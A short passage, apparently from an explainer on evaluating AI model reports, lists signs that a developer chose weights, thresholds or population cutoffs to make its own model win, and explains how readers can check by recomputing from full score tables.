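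- The report gives only one average, although the data would allow others.
- The chosen τ or ε lies just past a point where the winner changes. A τ of 0.35 would be suspicious in the example.
- The weights differ from those in the developer's previous report, and nobody explains why.
- The stated reason doesn't fit the weights, as when a developer claims to measure agreement with humanity but counts every country equally.
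- A minimum sample size happens to remove the population where the developer's model scores worst.
- The researcher merged, split or corrected populations in ways that help one model, and did not treat similar populations the same way.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, a small sample may be too noisy to use. If the report includes the full table of scores, a reader can add the excluded population back and see whether the winner changes.
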